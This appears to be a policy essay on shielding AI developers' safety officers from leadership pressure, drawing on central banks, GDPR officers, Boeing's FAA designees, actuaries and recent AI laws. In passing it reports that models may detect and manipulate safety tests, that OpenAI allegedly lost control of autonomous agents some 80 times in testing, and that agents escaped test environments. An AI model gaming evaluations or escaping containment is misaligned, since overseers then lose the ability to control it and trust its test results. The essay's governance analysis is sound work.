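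Tucker allows a central bank to make decisions that happen to help borrowers and hurt savers, as long as legislators broadly foresaw such effects. But the bank shouldn't set interest rates in order to help either group. By the same reasoning, a safety officer could decide whether a model meets a standard that someone else has set, but shouldn't decide whether curing some patients sooner justifies a risk to everyone.

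Anthropic's Risk Reports consider whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks, and the company asks its Responsible Scaling Officer to help make that judgement. A narrower mandate would probably be easier to protect, because leaders could dispute less of it.

Tucker's conditions are too strict for a company in one respect. They are meant to stop democracies from giving away decisions that belong to voters, but voters have no direct say in a developer's releases, so they lose nothing when a chief executive hands those decisions to a safety officer. If the officer's mandate fails the conditions, that is a weak reason to leave the decisions with the chief executive and a better reason to have legislators set the standard.

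### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do that calls for stronger protection. The developer usually writes the threshold, designs the tests and judges the results. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is unusually precise. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

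The threshold would also apply if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. If effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, used to grow ninefold in a year, doubling that pace would mean growing about 81-fold in a year.

This is numerical, as an inflation target is, but much of it depends on judgement. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and judge whether automation or extra hiring caused the change. Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to answer such questions. Two honest officers could disagree, and an officer under pressure could choose a convenient baseline. In the policy, Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

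Even a perfect test would measure only capability, and a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker model without them. An officer could use a threshold to decide when to act, but not to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Incident counts

Counting accidents avoids the problem of predicting them. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. A regulator could ask every developer for a monthly count of such incidents.

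The incident count depends heavily on how hard the developer looks. A developer that monitors all its agents will find more incidents than a careless one that monitors few. An officer whose job depended on a low count could lower it by running fewer difficult tests, turning off some monitoring or defining an incident narrowly. Each of these would make the developer less safe, or at least less aware of the danger.

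It is also unclear how much small incidents reveal about large ones. Eighty escapes from test environments are good evidence that a company's containment is poor, but much weaker evidence about whether a future model could do irreversible damage.

### The estimated probability of catastrophe

The most natural target is the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, as in Gan's ceiling on monthly risk. Such a target requires people to state how much risk they accept and lets them weigh capabilities and safeguards together.

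Outsiders couldn't tell whether a safety officer had met a target for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one developer runs a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another runs a 5% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years safely, and the second has about a 60% chance. If you started with even odds on which developer you were watching, ten safe years should only move you to odds of about 3 to 2 that it was the careful one.

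The officer or a colleague would probably also produce the estimate, which is like letting a central bank calculate the inflation rate it is judged by. Leaders who wanted a release wouldn't need to overrule anyone if they could get a few assumptions in the estimate changed.

An outside panel would help, especially if its members also forecast smaller events that happen often enough to check the forecasts, such as escapes during testing. A good record on these would be some evidence of sound judgement, but not strong evidence that the panel can forecast events that have never happened.

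### OpenAI's perplexity limit

OpenAI has made the proposal that most resembles an inflation target. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist called for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

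Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Suppose a model predicts a three-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

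Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures it on some of its own unpublished code after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects models to gain further major abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

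If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability OpenAI's models assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%, and the next set of abilities would appear at about 50%. Very different models therefore have similar scores, and a small measurement error could determine whether a model was over the limit.

One advantage of the proposal is that a developer can measure the loss before it has a finished product to sell. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also consider a concrete number harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety argument.

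However, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman didn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Developers currently measure loss on their own code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with shared test data.

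#### Jared Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, whom the company made its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives them as follows:

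- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Developers can change the score through the way they set up training or format the test.
- A limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The figures for four OpenAI models support the first point.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
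|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Across 19 downloadable models, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. On that estimate, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The true effect might be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into the later stages. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

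#### How a developer could game it

A developer facing a perplexity limit has to make its model appear worse than it is, which is easier than appearing better, as students who cheat in an exam must do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

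An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, or train on data that makes prediction worse without greatly reducing the model's abilities. Auditors would need to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was relaxed.

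Whoever sets the limit would also have to revise it often. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, shows that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. Each revision would give developers another chance to argue for a looser limit.

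Several countries once used indirect targets like this, trying to control inflation by targeting the exchange rate or the money supply. Muscatelli notes that the collapse of such arrangements led some of them to reform their central banks. A perplexity limit protects people only as long as lower perplexity is associated with greater danger, and the limit would give developers a strong incentive to weaken that association.

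Limiting computing power is another possibility. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that developers use a smaller share to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%. An auditor can measure computing power more easily than danger. But a company could relabel its capabilities research as safety research, and some projects serve both purposes.

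### Evidence that may come too late

Inflation figures arrive monthly, and currency traders react to a bad decision within minutes, as they did when the lira fell in July 2018. A governor who gives in to pressure usually suffers for it fairly soon. Resisting may be unpopular at first, because higher interest rates hurt before they help, but the governor can later point to lower inflation.

A safety officer may never get that kind of vindication. If the officer approves a dangerous model, months could pass without any trouble, and the first clear sign of danger might be a catastrophe. If the officer refuses it, nobody can prove that it would have caused harm, but the developer immediately loses revenue and annoys customers. Even an officer who is right every time can therefore make caution look expensive and pointless.

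A partial remedy is to have officers publish, before a release, how they expect the model to behave. Outsiders could then compare those predictions with test results. If OpenAI's safety staff had published a forecast for Astra, the British AI Security Institute's later simulations would have been a fair test of it. Such comparisons would reveal overconfidence within weeks, though only about behaviour that testers can safely provoke.

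### One developer among several

A central bank controls its own currency, so although foreign oil prices can push inflation up for a while, the bank can bring it down again over several years whatever other countries do. An AI developer controls only its own contribution to the danger from AI.

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one developer stops completely, the total falls to about 7.8%. But if the other four hurry to win its customers and their risk rises to 2.5% each, the total returns to about 9.6%, and the developer that stopped has given up its business without reducing the risk.

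Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its policy, and requires its board and trustees to approve any decision in which comparison with rivals plays a major role. The reasoning can be correct for one company and still fail for the industry. Each of the five companies in the example can truthfully claim that its own work adds less than two percentage points to the total risk, but if all of them continue for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%. If a safety officer's target is to be no worse than competitors, those competitors can loosen it by lowering their own standards.

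A fixed limit on the company's own risk would be closer to an inflation target, because an officer could enforce it without anyone else's cooperation. But the company could lose its lead without much benefit to the public. OpenAI's proposal handles this better because its limits would apply to every developer at once, so a cautious one wouldn't fall behind. For that to work, the score has to mean the same thing at every company, and someone who works for none of them has to measure it.

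## Could law or contract supply the missing protections?

Several countries already protect certain employees of private companies from their managers, so a similar law for safety officers at AI developers would have precedents. None of the main AI safety rules in California, New York and the European Union gives safety officers a secure term or makes it harder for company leaders to overrule them. A company could promise both by contract, but it could usually break the contract and pay damages instead.

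### Caputo's proposal and Tallarita's doubt

As of October 2024, when Caputo wrote, OpenAI's leaders appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. The members changed every year, and OpenAI's framework didn't protect them from removal. The board relied on this group to learn whether a model was dangerous, so the chief executive controlled the information the board needed to oversee the chief executive's decisions.

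Caputo's remedy has four parts:

- Members of the advisory group and the team that tests models get protection from removal.
- The board ratifies their appointments instead of merely being consulted.
- The company sets aside money for their work that doesn't depend on its continued growth.
- They report directly to the board.

The third part addresses indirect pressure. Staff who expect layoffs if revenue falls short have a reason to approve a release even if nobody threatens them. A fund of this kind would also have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had to ask for the computing power it had been promised.

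Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that such bodies can survive. In Caputo's summary, a company's leaders will sweep aside any internal team unless some power in the company's basic structure can counter the chief executive. In a 2024 Jotwell review of Tallarita's argument, Matteo Gatti explains why even a formal power may not be enough: Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff came close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita also thinks that a company strictly barred from putting profit first would raise less money than rivals with vaguer commitments.

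This argument is strong against protections that one company adopts alone. It is weaker against a law covering every large developer, because staff and investors couldn't escape the rule by moving to a competitor in the same country. A protected safety officer is also less threatening than a board that dismisses a popular chief executive. OpenAI's employees revolted to save Altman's job, but they might not have revolted over a month's delay to a model.

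Tallarita thinks independence has to come with some reason to pursue the social goal, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). A law wouldn't supply that reason. Tenure lets an officer refuse a release without fear of being fired, but it doesn't make them look hard for problems.

Later proposals have been more modest. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals and require the board's approval before deploying models above some level of capability. Not For Private Gain proposes that OpenAI disclose when its Safety and Security Committee has used its powers and what staff and money the committee has. Neither proposal would protect anyone from dismissal.

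### What a contract can do

A developer could give its safety officer a three-year contract that allows dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. But American courts rarely order a company to keep employing someone. They usually award damages, so the contract would make dismissal more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

The price of dismissing the officer could be small. If the officer earns $2 million a year and the company dismisses them on the first day, it might owe about $6 million. If delaying a model costs the company $10 million a day, it would recover that money by avoiding less than 15 hours of delay. A much larger payment would deter the company more, but it would also reward the officer for provoking a dismissal.

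The officer and the company can also settle privately, and the officer may agree to keep quiet. A contract works better when an outsider can enforce it, as California's attorney general can with OpenAI's memorandum. A government that buys a developer's models could ask for similar terms.

### Officers whom the law already protects

#### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and monitors whether the organisation obeys it. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management but has no veto, so managers can ignore the advice.

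Article 38(3) also depends on the company's motive. A company can still dismiss an officer for another reason, such as a reorganisation, and the officer must then argue that this was a pretext. German law mostly closes this gap. If the law requires a company to have a data protection officer, the company can remove that person only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. If the officer is an employee, the company also needs just cause to end their employment, both during the appointment and for a year afterwards.

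The rule came before the courts after Leistritz, a German engineering company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, within six months of appointing her. The company said it was outsourcing the work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that Germany could protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, provided that companies could still remove one who was unqualified or failed to do the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided in her favour, about four years after the dismissal. The law protected her income and legal position, but a ruling that took four years would come too late for a safety officer to affect a release.

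In a second case, X-FAB Dresden removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company uses personal data. The German court later upheld the removal. A similar test would probably disqualify a safety officer who also runs research or decides when products launch.

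Evidence of how the role works in practice is mixed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reported in January 2024 on a survey with more than 17,000 replies. Most officers who replied said they had clear tasks and received no instructions about how to perform them. But the regulators also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. The survey may understate the problems, because officers who had given in to pressure might not have admitted it.

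#### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify designs and aircraft on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays its own certifying employees, but in this role they represent the FAA. Their certification resembles a release decision more than a privacy officer's advice does, because the company needs their approval.

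The arrangement failed badly before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In its final report in 2020, a House committee found that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when flight-control software called MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

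Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act prohibits supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft from interfering with these employees' work, including by harassing or threatening them or giving them duties that conflict with it. The FAA must also approve each new representative, so a company no longer has sole control over who fills the role.

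In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that reorganising the unit at Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, the agency alleged that an employee had pressed one of these representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards.

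That allegation is evidence both for and against the law. The pressure continued after 2020, but the representative had recorded a judgement that the FAA could later check against a written standard. AI developers have fewer such standards, so interference would be harder to prove.

#### Appointed actuaries

Insurers must hold enough money to pay future claims, and managers may be tempted to underestimate the amount. Under the annual reporting rules that American states use, a property insurer's board appoints a qualified actuary, who gives a written opinion on the insurer's reserves every year.

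If the insurer replaces the actuary, it has to notify the state regulator within five business days. It then has ten more business days to send a letter listing any disagreements from the previous two years about the actuary's opinion, including resolved ones. The insurer must also ask the former actuary to state in writing whether the letter is accurate, and pass the answer to the regulator. The insurer can still replace the actuary, but these rules make it hard to hide the reason.

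An insurer can make the role almost meaningless by letting its appointed actuary also run the company, as happened in Britain. Roy Ranson was the appointed actuary of Equitable Life, a large British insurer, and from 1991 to 1997 he was also its chief executive. Equitable closed to new customers in 2000, after promising some policyholders more than it could comfortably afford. Lord Penrose's official inquiry, published in 2004, found that the rest of the board had been poorly placed to challenge Ranson. Britain replaced the appointed actuary with other roles the same year.

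### What AI law adds so far

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

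| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | The developer describes its own governance practices | Same | Oversight by the board or a similar body, and defined roles below it |
| Resources for safety staff | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Staff, money, information and computing power |
| Retaliation | Banned for certain disclosures | Nothing | Avoiding it is one example of a healthy risk culture |
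| Tenure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Overruling safety staff | Nothing | Nothing | The developer keeps a record of key decisions for the regulator |

#### California and New York

Both states require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to describe its "internal governance practices", but doesn't require it to appoint a safety officer. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

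In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company could make a safety officer's tenure legally enforceable by writing it into its framework. But if delay costs the company $10 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than the cost of two and a half hours' delay. The company could also change the framework first and explain the change afterwards.

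The penalties also give developers a reason to promise less, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework. A developer is unlikely to bind itself to a rule on tenure when it can leave the rule in a voluntary document or omit it.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or even their own manager that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A safety officer who gives this reason for opposing a release has therefore probably made a protected disclosure.

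If the officer is dismissed and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The order might keep the officer in the post, much as court orders kept Lisa Cook at the Fed.

However, an officer will often refuse a release because nobody can rule out a danger, as OpenAI's staff couldn't with Astra in August. That uncertainty may not amount to reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of a few kinds of incident. The protection is therefore weakest when the evidence is ambiguous. It also doesn't stop leaders from keeping the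 officer and releasing the model anyway.

Anthropic's trustees and members of OpenAI's safety committee probably aren't covered, because they aren't employees in those roles. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The same revisions cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York has no equivalent section (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But the amended act creates an office in the state's financial services department to enforce it, and section 1429 lets that office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The office could plausibly use this power to make developers report when leaders overrule safety staff. Such a rule would need no new statute, though a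 developer might challenge it in court.

#### The EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes furthest on how a developer should organise its safety work. A developer can comply by giving a board committee oversight and making at least one senior executive responsible for monitoring risk. That executive must not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan might not qualify because he is Anthropic's chief science officer, but the company could give the role to someone else.

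The code also lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Its example of non-retaliation covers people who give the authorities information about risks. A developer could follow the code and still replace the monitoring executive immediately after an argument over a release.

Developers must record the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and give that record to the EU's AI Office if it asks. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to report an override. But the record doesn't have to include the safety officer's own view, and the AI Office has to know enough to ask for the record.

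Other laws may soon change this. Illinois has enacted legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal draft from June would require published frameworks but also block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An outside assessor could be a well-informed reader of override reports, but it wouldn't by itself protect the officer who wrote them.

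### A rule that leaders report every override

A law could leave the final decision with a company's leaders but require something like Australia's override procedure, in which both sides put their reasons in writing. European guidance on data protection officers already recommends writing down the reasons for not following their advice. For an AI developer, a useful version would have several parts:

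- The safety officer writes a recommendation on every major release, including those they support.
- The board and a regulator receive the officer's words unedited before the release, with the leaders' reasons if they reject the advice.
- If the company dismisses or reassigns the officer, or cuts their budget, within a year of a disagreement, the officer sends the regulator their own account.

The first part matters because leaders could otherwise persuade an officer not to object formally, leaving nothing to report. Insurers' actuaries must give an opinion every year, so they can't stay silent to avoid a dispute. The requirement for unedited text would stop a manager from removing a recommendation, as one reportedly did with Google's Bard.

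A regulator that received these reports could ask questions before a release instead of learning about the dispute from a former employee years later. It could also compare developers. If one company's leaders had overruled their safety officer five times in a year and another's never had, the regulator would know which company to examine first, though it would have to check whether the second company's officer had stopped objecting.

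Reporting is much less effective if the regulator cannot act on the reports. The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, and order recalls. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a release.

Officers may also write less candidly if every sentence could appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper, and company lawyers may tell them to raise concerns by telephone. Keeping the reports confidential, as California already does with incident reports, would help. But secrecy would also remove one deterrent to overruling the officer, the risk of public embarrassment. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the regulator at once and publish a summary a few months later, without technical details that could help an attacker.

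The rule also would not cover decisions that never reach the safety officer, such as the decision to continue the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. To cover them, the law would have to apply to dangerous tests as well as releases and specify which alerts the officer must see.

### Would a protected officer have too much power?

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that people who can override a company's investors may use that power too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling indefinitely.

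Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made a similar mistake in 2023. It nearly destroyed the company, and some of the staff most concerned about safety later left to start competitors. They approve of the "kill switch", their term for the stockholders' power to abolish Anthropic's trust.

Two cases are not many, and it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been safer if its board had done nothing. Both boards also made much broader decisions than whether one model is ready for release. But the objection is right that a protected official can be badly wrong and have little reason to notice. Investors are a poor choice to correct that official, because they profit from the release while outsiders bear much of the risk. The reporting rule answers the objection better than a veto would, since leaders could still overrule a mistaken officer if they explained why. An independent body could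 also have the power to remove an officer for incompetence.

Caputo accepts that independent safety teams would slow decisions and use money that could deliver benefits elsewhere. Most of that delay would come from the safety work itself, because writing down a disagreement takes little time. The law could give the officer two weeks to respond. If the officer didn't, leaders could proceed and report that they had received no recommendation. If defenders needed a model during an attack, leaders could release it first and report within a day. Leaders would be tempted to call too many releases emergencies, but the regulator would at least have a list of those releases.

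Capture is harder to prevent. A law could require that the officer be paid in cash instead of company shares, serve a single term so that they needn't please anyone to win another, and hold no second job in research or product development. Ranson's two roles at Equitable Life show why the last restriction matters. These rules wouldn't remove friendship or a shared belief that the company must win, which may influence an officer more than money does.

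Protection could also leave the officer less informed. Engineers might say less if they know a regulator may hear of it, and a chief executive might stop inviting the officer to meetings. The officer would need direct access to test results and monitoring logs, and staff who can interpret them. Even that might not be enough, because Boeing's representatives had the crucial test result and still didn't pass it on. A law should therefore also make reporting such findings a duty.

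Finally, a company that has to appoint a protected officer will prefer someone agreeable, and tenure would then make that person hard to replace. Board ratification helps only if the directors want a more independent candidate than the chief executive does. A regulator could approve each appointment, as the FAA does, and reject people with obvious conflicts of interest or too little expertise, but it couldn't easily tell who would resist pressure. Posen's argument about central banks applies here too, since legal protection achieves little if nobody with influence wants the official to use it.

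Leaders would never need to overrule a compliant officer, so override reports wouldn't expose one, but the officer's recommendations might. If the officer approved every release and outside testers repeatedly found serious problems within weeks, those recommendations would give the board and the regulator written evidence of poor judgement.
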